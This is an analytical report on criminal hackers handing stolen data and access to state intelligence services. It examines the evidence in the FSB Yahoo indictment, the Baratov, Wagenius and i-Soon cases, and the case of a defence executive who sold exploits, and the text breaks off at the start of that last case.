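# Handoffs of stolen data and access from criminal hackers to state intelligence services

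## How criminal hacking can serve a state, and what would prove it

Criminal hackers break into computer networks for money, while state intelligence services do it for information and sometimes to do damage. Both want many of the same things, such as passwords, mailboxes, customer records and design files, and what a criminal steals can end up with a spy agency. In such a handoff, stolen data or access to a hacked system passes from one group to another. An intelligence officer may have ordered the theft, the thief may have looked for a buyer, or the agency may have secretly taken the data or access from the thief. Governments, security companies and journalists have described all three, but the strength of the evidence varies widely.

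### The criminals and the services

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025), most criminal hackers specialise in one part of the work and buy the rest from each other. Initial access brokers, for instance, break into networks and sell the access. Ransomware groups regularly buy from them. These groups encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, and most now also copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a "data leak site". In March 2024 a user of the criminal forum RAMP with links to one such group advertised for access to Dutch and French organisations, and offered 2–5% more for hospitals.

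Other criminals run a botnet, a set of infected computers controlled by one operator, and sometimes split off a part to be managed separately, called a sub-botnet. Botnets can be very large. US prosecutors estimated that GameOver Zeus, which was built to steal banking passwords, contained between 500,000 and 1 million machines, according to *Dark Covenant* (2021), the US security company Recorded Future's study of ties between Russian hackers and the Russian state.

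Three Russian agencies and one Chinese ministry matter most on the state side. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Foreign Intelligence Services* (2025) describes the Russian agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) is the main civilian agency for espionage abroad. The Federal Security Service (FSB) inherited most of the Soviet KGB's domestic work and increasingly operates abroad too. The GRU, the military intelligence agency, also carries out sabotage and assassinations. All three have hacking units, their duties overlap, and they compete for favour with the leadership. So evidence that a hacker worked for "Russian intelligence" does not show which agency he worked for, or whether the others knew.

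The FSB has the most natural contact with criminals because it also polices them. In *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against officers of the FSB unit that served as the FBI's contact in Moscow on cybercrime. Milan Patel, a former chief technology officer of the FBI's cyber division, recalled that Russians the FBI had asked about would disappear and later turn up working for their government. Recorded Future, which quotes him, says the recruitment is sometimes coercive, with officers arresting a talented hacker and offering him a choice between prison and a salary.

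China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) combines counterintelligence with surveillance at home and abroad (Greitens, *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, 2025). It also conducts most of China's cyberespionage worldwide, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). Some of its hackers appear to be private contractors who also commit crimes for profit. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes that one group, which it calls APT41, is most likely an MSS contractor, and has tracked the group's long record of crime for profit, mostly against the video game industry.

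Moonlighting of that kind is not a handoff, because nothing has to pass from one group to another. The same is true when North Korea's state hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the government.

### Data and access

Criminals sell both stolen data and access. Data means files already copied out of a system. Access means a working way in, such as a password, a login cookie (the small file that keeps a browser signed in) or installed malware. Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes a yearly cybercrime assessment that examines where criminals trade each. *IOCTA 2025* (2025) is eucrim's summary of that assessment.

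The difference between stolen data and access matters to a buyer. A victim can end access by resetting passwords or cleaning its machines, but it cannot take back data that has already been copied. The hackers in the Yahoo case lost their access to the company in September 2016 but, prosecutors allege, kept using what they had stolen until at least December. Access, however, lets an intelligence service look around and choose what to take, and the criminal who sold it never has to learn what the service wanted.

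Resold data is much harder for an investigator to trace than resold access. When access changes hands, a second set of tools or a second operator may show up on the same infected machine, where a careful examination can find it. Stolen data is passed on using computers that the victim never sees, so a shortage of documented cases is unsurprising.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are data that criminals could hand to a state, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Developers keep the weights of their most capable models secret, and both criminals and intelligence services could have reasons to want them. A criminal group that stole them might be working on a state's orders, might look for a state buyer afterwards, or might run the model for its own ends. The record of ordinary hacking offers some guide to which is more likely.

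### Four relations between criminals and a state

Tasking means a state officer tells a criminal what to steal or whom to hack, before or during the intrusion. In the Yahoo case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, two FSB officers gave a hacker in Canada a list of more than 80 email accounts and paid him for the passwords.

In resale, criminals steal data or access on their own initiative and then offer it to a state. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes US prosecutors as alleging that Cameron Wagenius, an American soldier, spent over two weeks in November 2024 trying to sell stolen information to what he believed was a foreign military intelligence service.

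Covert use means a state service exploits criminals' infected machines or servers without their agreement. In 2022 Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Turla, a hacking group it links to the FSB, had re-registered expired web domains that an old criminal malware called Andromeda still contacted for instructions, and had used the remaining infections to reach selected targets in Ukraine.

Protection means a state shields criminals from arrest or extradition, whether or not it asks for work in return. In 2009, US agents told the FSB about Roman Seleznev, a Russian who sold stolen payment cards. Within about a month he deleted his forum profiles, and he then carried on under new names. US prosecutors concluded that the FSB had probably warned him, according to court documents cited by Recorded Future.

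Protection is the relationship that people most often mistake for tasking. When the newspaper Novaya Gazeta asked Ilya Ponomarev, then a member of the Russian parliament, whether the FSB had recruited a certain payments entrepreneur, he said he had no information that it had. He said nobody could work in that market without cover from the FSB or the interior ministry, but "protection is one thing, and the agents are another". Some protection doesn't require a corrupt official. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and the FSB has no formal power to investigate crimes committed abroad, as The Record points out in *Eduard Benderskiy*, an article on a former Russian intelligence officer. A Russian hacker who robs only foreigners may therefore stay free for years without having done the state any favour.

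Russia has more recently become selective about which criminal hackers it shelters. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) finds that Russian police have raided money-laundering services while leaving senior ransomware figures largely alone, and infers that the state spares those who are useful to it. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on a lack of arrests, which bribery or good connections could also explain.

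Resale can also be hard to classify, because a state can buy on a criminal market like any other customer and the seller may never learn who paid. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes that hackers working for the SVR entered European organisations in 2021 with credentials that "likely" came from someone else's password-stealing malware. If so, access passed from criminals to a state, but the criminals may not have chosen to serve one. GRU hackers have also used criminals' software and rented criminals' servers in Ukraine, but this shows only that the GRU uses criminal markets, not that it obtained stolen data or access to a victim's network from them.

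Access can also pass from a state's hackers to criminals. In August 2024 the FBI and two other US agencies said a group of hackers in Iran had broken into organisations and then helped ransomware crews attack them in exchange for a share of the profits. The agencies thought the group was also stealing data for the Iranian government, and that the government had probably not approved the ransomware attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks the same hackers, could not confirm the collaboration.

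Recorded Future instead sorts cases by how close the criminal is to the state, using the categories of direct links, indirect affiliations and tacit agreement. This scheme can mislead readers about handoffs. Its direct links include Alexey Stroganov, a card thief who befriended a member of parliament and whose lawyers cited official awards in his defence. The connection may well have been direct, but the account of it includes no transfer of stolen data.

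### The four links of a proven handoff

Proving a handoff requires showing four things: criminals carried out an intrusion, it yielded material that a state wanted, the material was transferred to the state, and the state used it. In covert use, the state takes the material instead of being given it by the hackers. When a state only protects the hackers, no transfer takes place.

Even a finding that a criminal carried out an intrusion can be wrong, because state hackers sometimes pose as criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group investigated a Chinese espionage group that left a ransom note largely copied from a known ransomware gang, with which it had no established connection. Attribution therefore requires establishing both who carried out an intrusion and who ordered it, and an investigator who knows the first may still not know the second.

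Most public argument concerns the second link. Criminals reach defence suppliers and ministries without any help from a state, yet when a ransomware group hits one, commentators conclude that a state must have been behind it. If a group attacks 200 organisations in a year purely for money, and one in twenty happens to hold government, military or research files, ten of its victims will look like the choices of a spy agency. Such coincidences are a serious possibility, since in 2024 Google's incident responders handled almost four times as many intrusions by profit-seekers as by states.

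The criminals' own methods increase the overlap between what they steal and what intelligence services want. Google Threat Intelligence Group found instructions in which the ransomware group Conti told its members to look first for confidential files, scanned documents, personnel records and company projects. Conti wanted them as leverage in ransom negotiations, but an intelligence service would look for much the same material. Location also increases the overlap, since Russian hackers who avoid Russian victims for their own safety will mostly hit countries that the Russian services also spy on.

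Evgeny Nikulin, a Russian hacker, stole user credentials from LinkedIn and Dropbox. Recorded Future judges that the data would have been of high value to Russian intelligence, but says it is not publicly known whether he ever tried to sell it to the government. He did negotiate sales to other hackers. His case therefore supports the first two links but provides no evidence for the third.

Broad official language can also obscure the difference between serving a state's interests and giving it stolen data. Europol's *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025) describes criminal networks that work mainly for money while their actions serve "directly or indirectly" the interests of hostile states. A theft can serve a state indirectly even if the state never obtains the files. When criminals publish stolen data on a leak site, any intelligence service can download it, so finding one of those documents at a spy agency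 would not show that the thieves had delivered it.

A missing third link is still not evidence of innocence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Warns of “Shadow Alliance” Between States and Criminals*, Europol also warns that states outsource to criminals partly so they can deny involvement. An outside observer could not tell a well-hidden order from a coincidence. Suitable targets are a reason to look for a transfer, but they don't prove that one happened.

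### Kinds of evidence

The sources that bear on these links differ in what they can reach.

- **Court records** come from investigators who can compel email providers and banks to hand over records, so they can name officers and give dates and payments. But an indictment is an allegation, as the U.S. Department of Justice itself reminds readers, and charges against an officer who stays in Russia are unlikely ever to face a defence lawyer.
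- **Botnet forensics** draws on the criminals' own servers, where analysts can sometimes read the exact searches that an operator ran on infected machines. A search for secret documents is strong evidence of what someone wanted. It says little about who received the results.
- **Government statements**, such as sanctions notices, may draw on intercepted messages and informants, and for that reason they often withhold their basis. Some lean on the press: the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Cyber Units* credits media reporting for the FSB's close connections with criminal hackers, and anyone who counts it alongside those news stories counts the same evidence twice.
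- **Leaked messages** catch criminals talking among themselves, with less reason to pose for outsiders. A leak may be partial, however, and people boast to colleagues. Recorded Future calls the signs of tasking in the leaked Conti chats "anecdotal".
- **Incident investigations** examine the hacked machines themselves and can establish who arrived first and with what tools. The bargain between the two groups, if there was one, happened somewhere else.
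- **Statistical studies** can test whether attacks follow a state's interests across thousands of victims, which no single case can do. They cannot identify any particular handoff, and they inherit all the problems of the second link.
- **Theory** explains what a state and a criminal would each gain from an arrangement and when one of them would break it. It helps in judging how plausible an account is, but it cannot show that the thing took place.

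## Court records: FSB officers and the 2014 Yahoo breach

In February 2017 a federal grand jury in California indicted four men over the theft of data on more than 500 million Yahoo accounts. Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin were FSB officers, and Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov were criminal hackers. Baratov pleaded guilty and went to prison, while the other three have never appeared in an American court.

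The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* has 47 counts and gives dates for individual break-ins, messages and payments, so readers can follow the prosecutors' account of how stolen material passed from the thief to the officers. The indictment does not cover a separate 2013 breach that exposed more than 3 billion Yahoo accounts. News reports sometimes confuse the two breaches.

### Belan's return to Russia

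Belan, a Russian born in Latvia, was already wanted in the United States. Grand juries had indicted him in September 2012 and June 2013 over intrusions at three American e-commerce companies. In June 2013 police in a European country, which prosecutors do not name, arrested him at America's request, but he escaped to Russia before he could be extradited. On 26 July Interpol issued a Red Notice, which asks member countries, including Russia, to arrest a suspect. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Dokuchaev and Sushchin used him to get into Yahoo instead of detaining him.

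Dokuchaev worked in the FSB's Center 18, or Center for Information Security, which was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow on cybercrime. According to the American broadcaster RFE/RL, Sushchin worked there too. Sushchin, who outranked Dokuchaev, posed as head of information security at a Russian investment bank and monitored its employees' communications. The grand jury did not know whether the bank was aware he was an FSB officer. Prosecutors also describe a third man, "FSB Officer 3", as the senior FSB official at Center 18, but they do not name or charge him.

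So Belan was secretly working with the same FSB unit that American investigators would normally have asked for help with a hacker like him. Prosecutors stress that he lived where the FSB could arrest and prosecute him. But his freedom is weak evidence of a bargain, because a Russian who robs only foreigners can stay free without one. The work he allegedly did for the officers and the information they gave him are stronger evidence.

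### From a stolen database to selected mailboxes

The hackers entered Yahoo's network in early 2014, partly by using stolen employee credentials. Belan then located the two most important systems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

One was the user database, which held, for each account, the user's name, phone number, recovery email address, security questions and a secret value Yahoo used to make login cookies. It did not hold anyone's emails. In November and December 2014, Belan stole a copy of at least part of the database and moved at least some of that copy to a computer he controlled.

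The other was the account management tool, which Yahoo used to look up and edit individual accounts. An intruder with the tool could seize an account by changing its password. Dokuchaev allegedly did this on 9 October 2014 to the account of the chief executive of a metals company in a country bordering Russia. But a user is likely to notice when a password stops working. The tool also could not search the text of the records, so an intruder had to know already whose account he wanted.

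The stolen account records contained no email messages, but they let the hackers choose whose mail to read. Many people give a work address as their recovery email, so a search of the copied database for addresses at a particular company would turn up Yahoo users who probably worked there. The hackers could then look up those accounts in the tool and forge a login cookie for each one, which opened the mailbox without changing the password.

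At first the hackers needed programs running inside Yahoo's network to forge cookies. The secret values from the database later let them forge cookies from outside as well. Yahoo replaced an account's secret value whenever the user changed the password. Investigators compared the dates of password changes with the attempts to forge cookies, and found that the forgeries failed on accounts whose passwords had changed since the theft and worked on the rest. This is good evidence that the cookies came from the copy of the database that Belan took, though no defence expert has challenged it because nobody has stood trial.

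The FSB officers read much of the stolen email themselves. On 20 July 2015 Dokuchaev sent Sushchin a forged cookie, with instructions and a screenshot of a program for loading it. On 26 February 2016 he opened the accounts of three officers of an American cloud storage company. He also got into the email of a reporter for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, a Russian deputy consul general, and a consultant who had analysed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization.

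The most complete example concerns a former economics minister of a country bordering Russia, and his wife. On 18 December 2015 FSB Officer 3 gave Sushchin information about a company the couple controlled. Three days later Dokuchaev sent Sushchin a forged cookie for the wife's account, and Sushchin sent back a report on the couple the same day. Prosecutors allege all four links of a handoff in this case, from the intrusion to the state's use of what it yielded, and give dates for the last two. In May 2016 Belan forged another cookie for the same account, so he was apparently still helping with individual targets a year and a half after he copied the database.

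The group was selective about which accounts it read. It stole data on more than 500 million accounts and used forged cookies to read the contents of more than 6,500, or about one in 77,000.

But that percentage leaves out some of the accounts the group opened with forged cookies. Belan also forged cookies for more than 30 million accounts, about 6% of the total, to copy their contact lists for his own spam scheme. He made at least 17,000 of these cookies on 16 July 2015 alone. The whole group is said to have read the contents of 6,500 accounts, so the spam scheme involved over 4,000 times as many.

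Some of the 6,500 accounts look much more like Belan's targets than the FSB's. In July 2015, for example, he opened the accounts of 14 employees of a Swiss bitcoin company. Prosecutors do not say how many of the 6,500 were of interest to the FSB officers and how many to Belan.

Prosecutors also accused Belan and both officers of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government) and ordinary theft of trade secrets. The alleged secrets were the database, information about how the account management tool worked, and the source code that Yahoo used to make login cookies, which the three allegedly stole in August 2015. Of everything taken from Yahoo, the source code is the closest thing to the weights of an AI model, because it was the company's own technology. But the group seems to have wanted it to get into mailboxes, so the theft is a poor precedent for a state that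 wants the technology itself.

### What Belan and the officers gave each other

Belan gave the FSB officers access to Yahoo before he gave them stolen data. Dokuchaev was using Yahoo's account management tool in October 2014, a month before Belan copied the database. On 8 October 2016, after the group had lost access to Yahoo's network, Belan was still searching at least 15 users' mail for gift cards.

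In return, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges, the officers told Belan about FSB investigations of hackers and the methods the FSB used to identify them. The one dated example is from 25 July 2016, when Dokuchaev described to Belan how the FSB used informants against hackers whose servers were hard to trace. This suggests that Dokuchaev wanted to keep Belan at liberty. But the exchange took place more than 20 months after Belan first copied the database, so it cannot show what the officers promised him at the start.

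Belan may not have received any money from the FSB. Prosecutors say the officers paid criminal hackers, but every payment they describe went to Baratov. What Belan had was the opportunity to steal from Yahoo's users on his own account, and he used it in several ways:

- He altered some of Yahoo's search servers so that people looking for erectile dysfunction drugs saw a fraudulent link, which led them to an online pharmacy that paid him commission.
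- He searched users' mail for credit card details, in at least eight accounts on one day in June 2015.
- He looked for gift cards by searching for the address from which a large online retailer sent them.
- He forged the 30 million cookies for the spam scheme.

It is not clear that the officers approved of Belan making money on the side. Prosecutors charged them alongside him over the pharmacy scheme, but described no message in which either officer discussed it. The officers may have regarded the income as his wages, or just tolerated it. They had some reason to object, because forging tens of thousands of cookies on Yahoo's own machines risked exposing an operation that depended on secrecy.

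The indictment also leaves unclear how the arrangement began. Prosecutors say in general terms that the officers directed Belan to break into Yahoo, which would make the break-in tasking. But the specific acts they list include no order to him about Yahoo, though they include several dated orders to Baratov. Belan had attacked large American websites before he had any known connection with Center 18. He could have entered Yahoo for his own reasons and then let the officers in, either because they found out or because he offered. The later work on particular targets looks like tasking either way.

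### Baratov's hacking service

Baratov was born in Kazakhstan, moved to Canada at 12 and was hacking for hire by 14, according to CyberScoop's *Sentencing delayed for FSB’s email-popping hacker pawn*. He advertised on Russian-language websites and charged about $100 for the password to someone's email account.

He sent the target an email that seemed to come from the target's own email provider, with a link to a fake sign-in page that collected whatever the target typed. He then sent the customer a screenshot of the mailbox as proof, and supplied the password once the customer had paid. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Hacker Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Pleads Guilty* describes a plea agreement in which he admitted hacking more than 11,000 accounts this way between 2010 and his arrest in March 2017.

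The FSB officers used Baratov to get mail that Belan's access did not cover. On 10 October 2014, the day after Dokuchaev seized the metals executive's Yahoo account, he used the alias "Patrick Nagel" to ask Baratov for access to the Gmail account that had been its recovery address. The same day he requested access to a banker's Gmail account and more than 30 other accounts. By March 2016 he had requested access to at least 80 accounts, at least 50 of them at Google. The targets included an officer of the Russian interior ministry department that investigates cybercrime and three people who worked or had worked for a large Russian cybersecurity company.

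Most of Baratov's attempts failed. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in the indictment that he was often successful, but The Daily Beast's *Russia Spy Hack Case Rocked as Judge Stiff-Arms Feds* reports only eight successes in 80 attempts. The indictment lists eight password deliveries, two of which were for the same account.

When an attempt worked, the exchange was quick. On 16 November 2015 Dokuchaev ordered two accounts. The next day Baratov sent the password for one of them, and Dokuchaev paid him $104.20. At the advertised price, eight passwords would have cost about $800. In a count they dropped when the case ended, prosecutors alleged that Dokuchaev paid at least $1,000 in a single year. By either figure the FSB was a small customer, and its orders amounted to less than 1% of the number of accounts that Baratov hacked.

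As far as Baratov knew, the job was also an ordinary one. His lawyer, Andrew Mancilla, told The Register's *Canadian! fella! admits! hacking! Gmail! inboxes! amid! Yahoo! megahack!* (2017) that Baratov "had no idea who he was working for" and first learned of the FSB's involvement when the court unsealed the indictment. Prosecutors agreed that Baratov did not know the orders came from the Russian government, The Daily Beast reported from court in April 2018. Their agreement matters because a defence lawyer's word alone would be weak evidence.

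Prosecutors did not accept that Baratov was naive about his clients in general. His lawyers said that he usually assumed clients were jealous partners. Prosecutors replied that he could hardly have thought this of a man who ordered access to 80 mailboxes, and that he rarely asked customers about themselves or their plans. An FBI agent told the court about a customer who claimed to hurt or kill people for money and had sent Baratov a price list, after which Baratov continued to sell him passwords.

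Prosecutors asked for 94 months in prison and the defence for 45. Judge Vince Chhabria postponed the sentencing because he suspected the government wanted a long term over the Yahoo breach, in which he said Baratov had no part. A month later he imposed five years and a $250,000 fine. He accepted the prosecutors' argument that hacking chosen individuals for unknown clients was especially dangerous, remarking that jealous lovers have been known to beat former partners badly, according to The Daily Beast's *Russia-Connected Hacker Sentenced to 5 Years in U.S. Prison*.

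The government had also argued that a long sentence would discourage hackers from helping foreign intelligence services. That argument is weaker when the hacker did not know he was helping one. A harsh sentence might make hackers warier of anonymous orders in general, but it cannot help them recognise which clients are intelligence services. An intelligence service benefits from the hacker's ignorance because it gets passwords for about $100 each, and he cannot tell the police whom he worked for if they arrest him.

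The FSB therefore used Belan and Baratov in quite different ways. Belan had rare and valuable access, lived in Russia, and received confidential police information from his handlers. He must have known roughly who they were. Baratov worked from Canada, selling a cheap service to anyone. The FSB could not protect him there, and the police arrested him.

### What the guilty plea established

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2018) records Baratov's convictions on nine counts. He received 36 months for one count of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and a further 24 months for eight counts of aggravated identity theft, one for each time he delivered a password to Dokuchaev.

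In his plea, Baratov admitted that he agreed to hack at least 80 accounts for a customer, tried to do so, and sent that customer stolen passwords on eight occasions for money. These admissions are reliable because he was describing his own conduct and went to prison for it.

Baratov's admissions are much less useful as proof of Russian state involvement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he admitted that he had worked "on behalf of one of his FSB co-conspirators", but both sides agreed that he hadn't known this at the time. He could confirm what "Patrick Nagel" ordered, but he had to rely on the prosecutors' evidence that an FSB officer was behind the name. His plea shows that he did not contest that evidence, but no court tested it.

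Nor did any charge that he admitted depend on a benefit to Russia. The economic espionage counts did, and prosecutors brought those only against Belan and the two officers. The following therefore remains alleged and untried:

- Belan stole the database and gave the officers access to Yahoo.
- The officers forged cookies and read the mail of selected people.
- They passed Belan information from FSB investigations.
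- They intended the theft of Yahoo's trade secrets to benefit Russia and the FSB.

These are still serious allegations. They are specific, a grand jury found enough evidence to bring charges, and the details fit together, especially the results of the password comparison. The account seems likely to be broadly right, though no defence lawyer has tested it.

Official summaries of Baratov's plea have not always matched what he admitted. The day after he pleaded guilty, The Washington Times (2017) quoted a Justice Department statement that he had hacked more than 11,000 accounts "on behalf of the FSB conspirators and other customers". The version now on the department's website, last updated about three weeks later, links only the 80 accounts to the FSB and gives the 11,000 as a separate total. A reader of the first version could easily have concluded that the FSB was one of his main clients.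 Some news reports also wrongly said that he had pleaded guilty to a role in the Yahoo breach. He pleaded guilty to the conspiracy count that covered the breach, but he supplied passwords for accounts at other companies, and the judge said he had no involvement in the conspiracy to breach Yahoo.

### Dokuchaev's treason case

Russian authorities arrested Dokuchaev for treason in December 2016, before the American indictment. They also arrested Sergei Mikhailov, his superior at the Center for Information Security according to CyberScoop's *Hacker linked to Russian intelligence sentenced to five years in prison*, and accused both men of spying for the United States. A Russian court convicted Dokuchaev of treason in 2019.

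When the American charges became public in March 2017, US officials said they were not sure the Dokuchaev under arrest was the one they had indicted, according to a New York Times report cited by SiliconANGLE (2017). Later accounts treat them as the same man.

Dokuchaev's treason conviction makes it harder to treat his actions as Russian policy. If he was secretly helping the United States, he was not working only for the FSB. Russia accused him of passing secrets to the CIA, but that accusation alone does not show when he began or whether anyone was paying him in 2014. It therefore does not support SiliconANGLE's conclusion that, on Russia's version of events, the CIA was paying him when he ordered the Yahoo hack. Treason cases in Russia are also largely secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether he did what the court said.

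The officers may also have been working partly for themselves. Sushchin posed as an employee of a bank, and in April 2015 he sent Dokuchaev a list of email accounts belonging to the bank's staff and their families. He ordered Dokuchaev to target a senior board member, the man's wife and his secretary. The group also opened the accounts of a manager at an American private equity firm and a Nevada gaming official. An intelligence service might want such people's mail, but so might officers who hoped to make money from it. Prosecutors described only some of the victims as "of predictable interest to the FSB".

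On the whole, the evidence in the indictment favours the view that Dokuchaev was doing official work. Journalists, diplomats and the former minister of a neighbouring country are normal targets for a security service. Dokuchaev's superior gave him orders, and the senior official at Center 18 allegedly supplied information on one of the targets, so a private scheme would have needed all three men to take part. The treason conviction does not count strongly against this view, because it concerned what Dokuchaev told foreigners and not what he did to Yahoo.

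Prosecutors describe no order from anyone above Center 18. Their account, if true, shows that officers of one FSB unit used criminal hackers over nearly three years with the participation of the unit's senior official. It does not establish whether the FSB's leadership knew that the hacker who gave the officers access to Yahoo was also using Yahoo to sell erectile dysfunction drugs, or whether the leadership approved the operation at all.

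## Hackers who sold, or tried to sell, to a state

In the Yahoo case, Dokuchaev sought out Baratov, who sold passwords to anyone. A hacker who steals first and then looks for a state buyer has a harder job, because he has to reach a real intelligence officer without alerting the police. The officer has to decide whether the seller is a thief, a fraud or an undercover agent.

US prosecutors have described sellers who tried to reach state buyers in very different ways. An American soldier wrote to what he thought was a foreign spy agency, while a Chinese company stole data when it already had dozens of government offices as customers. An executive at a defence contractor left it to a Russian broker to find a state buyer.

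### An American soldier's emails

Cameron Wagenius, who called himself Kiberphant0m online, was a US Army communications specialist who served in South Korea and Texas and held a secret clearance. He and his partners defrauded at least ten organisations between April 2023 and December 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts* (2026).

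He also belonged to a group that stole data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud storage company. The hackers searched criminal markets for stolen Snowflake passwords and tried them on accounts without two-factor authentication. Their largest theft was of AT&T's call and text records for about 110 million people. These records show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. A spy agency could still use them to work out whom an official talks to.

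The group used the records for extortion. AT&T reportedly paid $370,000 to have them deleted, but Krebs on Security reported that Wagenius privately demanded another $500,000 from a victim that appears to be AT&T. In November 2024 he published the call records of a government official and of a former official's relatives, and threatened to release more.

Prosecutors say that in the same month he emailed what he believed was another country's military intelligence service and offered it stolen information. A few days after the exchange apparently ended, he searched Google for "can hacking be treason".

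Prosecutors did not name the country. Investigators had not confirmed that the address belonged to its intelligence service, according to *21-Year-Old Soldier Hacked Databases, Threatened to Leak Stolen Data, Feds Say* (2025), a news report on his second guilty plea. Prosecutors argued that what mattered was his belief that it did. 404 Media's *AT&T Hacker Tried to Sell Stolen Data to Foreign Government* notes that they also did not specify in the court filing what data he had offered. They described no sale or payment, and nobody has publicly explained why the emails stopped. The address may have been fake, or an officer may have read the offer and decided it was a trap.

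Wagenius may have wanted refuge more than money. In October 2024 he had searched for a country that would "not hand me over", for American soldiers defecting to Russia, and for the Russian embassy in Washington. He also looked into defecting to the country he was writing to. CyberScoop describes the attempted sale as part of a wider attempt to defect. One of his alleged partners, John Binns, visited the Russian embassy in Turkey to ask about citizenship before Turkish police arrested him, according to sources who spoke to Krebs on Security. A hacker who expects to be arrested has good reason to prefer a state to a criminal buyer, because only a state can offer him refuge.

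Wagenius's attempt to sell did not lead to his arrest. In late November 2024, the journalist Brian Krebs published evidence that Kiberphant0m was probably a soldier in South Korea. Federal agents searched Wagenius's barracks room in early December and took his laptop. His commanding officer then banned him from buying electronic devices, but he soon bought another laptop. Police arrested him on 20 December. In the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026), an FBI official said the arrest came within weeks of his public extortion threats.

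He pleaded guilty in two cases to transferring confidential phone records, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, extortion and aggravated identity theft, none of which is an espionage offence. Prosecutors first disclosed the emails in February 2025 as a reason to keep him in custody, so no jury has had to decide whether their account of the emails was right. On 25 September 2026 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 to his victims. In the Justice Department's statement that day, an official said Wagenius had "sought to traffic stolen information to a foreign intelligence service". The statement did not mention that investigators had been unable to confirm who he was emailing.

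*U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (Krebs, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the soldier made about $1,500 in total from selling stolen data. He had helped steal some of the most sensitive phone records in the United States, but he does not seem to have known anyone who would pay much for them.

### i-Soon and its government customers

On 5 March 2025 the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals. Eight were employees of Anxun Information Technology, a Chinese company usually called i-Soon, and two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's national police. The other two, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, faced separate indictments.

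i-Soon's main customers were Chinese government agencies. According to the Justice Department, it worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the MPS, had more than 100 employees at times, and took in tens of millions of dollars. Its victims included two New York newspapers, the US Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Commerce. Besides stolen mail, it sold the police training in how to hack.

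i-Soon charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into, while Baratov charged about $100. The difference is probably partly due to the targets, since a defence agency's mailbox is much harder to break into than that of someone who will type a password into a fake sign-in page. i-Soon may also have charged more because, unlike Baratov, it knew a government was paying.

Both sellers charged only for mailboxes they opened. This suits a buyer who cannot take a hacker to court, because the seller bears the risk of failure. A seller who is paid only on delivery also has little more to lose by breaking in first and then finding out which bureau is interested.

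Prosecutors allege that i-Soon's hacking included both tasking and resale. Its employees broke into some systems at the direction of the MSS and the police, according to SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China's iSoon 'Hackers-for-Hire' Operatives*. *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (Schneier, 2025) reports that in other cases the hackers chose their own targets and sold what they stole to government clients.

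It is less clear how often i-Soon found buyers for information it stole on speculation. The Record reports that the firm's hackers "often tried to sell" stolen information to the 43 bureaus, which were spread over at least 31 provinces and municipalities. The firm's revenue does not show how many of these attempts succeeded, because it also includes ordered break-ins and may include training and tools. The number of bureaus suggests that speculation was less risky for i-Soon than it would be for most thieves, because if the police in one province did not want a mailbox, the firm could offer it to the police in another.

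The American charges, which are still allegations, came about a year after someone leaked a collection of i-Soon's internal documents in 2024. The leak and the indictment may not be independent confirmation of each other, because the leaked files were public and US investigators could read them.

i-Soon is therefore good evidence that a state will buy data it did not order, if the allegations are true. But it is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals. The firm already had contracts with the agencies, and its staff were training their officers. When i-Soon's hackers stole something on speculation, they could offer it to people who had bought from them before, whereas a ransomware group with a stolen database would usually be starting from nothing.

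### Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai

Yin Kecheng worked more like a freelancer. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned him over a breach of its own network. According to an internal report obtained by Bloomberg News, the hackers penetrated at least 400 of the department's computers and stole more than 3,000 files.

Prosecutors quote messages in which Yin told a colleague that he preferred American targets and hoped to "break into a big target" and earn enough to buy a car. The messages are useful evidence of motive because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his greed to a colleague. They suggest that he expected a large American organisation's data to sell and was thinking about the money before he broke in. They do not show who he thought would pay.

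US officials call Zhou Shuai a Shanghai-based data broker, and sanctioned him and his company, Shanghai Heiying Information Technology. They say he "illegally acquired, brokered, and sold" data from American defence, communications, health and government networks, according to a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *The U.S. DoJ charges 12 Chinese nationals for state-linked cyber operations*.

A broker like this would save hackers from having to find their own customers, because the broker would know which agencies were buying. Zhou allegedly dealt in data that had already been stolen, whereas researchers suspect the broker known as UNC5174 of selling access to victims' networks.

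But a data broker can sell to companies and criminals as well as to a government, so the claim that Zhou sold the data does not by itself show that a Chinese agency received it. The statement lists the kinds of network the data came from but does not trace any file from a victim to a buyer, whereas prosecutors did this for some of the Yahoo mailboxes.

The United States has offered up to $2 million each for information leading to the arrest or conviction of Yin and Zhou.

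### A defence executive and a Russian broker

The clearest evidence of how a broker works comes from the case of Peter Williams, a thief who was not a hacker. Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a US defence contractor and unit of L3Harris. Trenchant makes hacking tools exclusively for the US government and its allies, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. These tools include zero-day exploits, code that breaks into software through flaws its maker does not yet know about.

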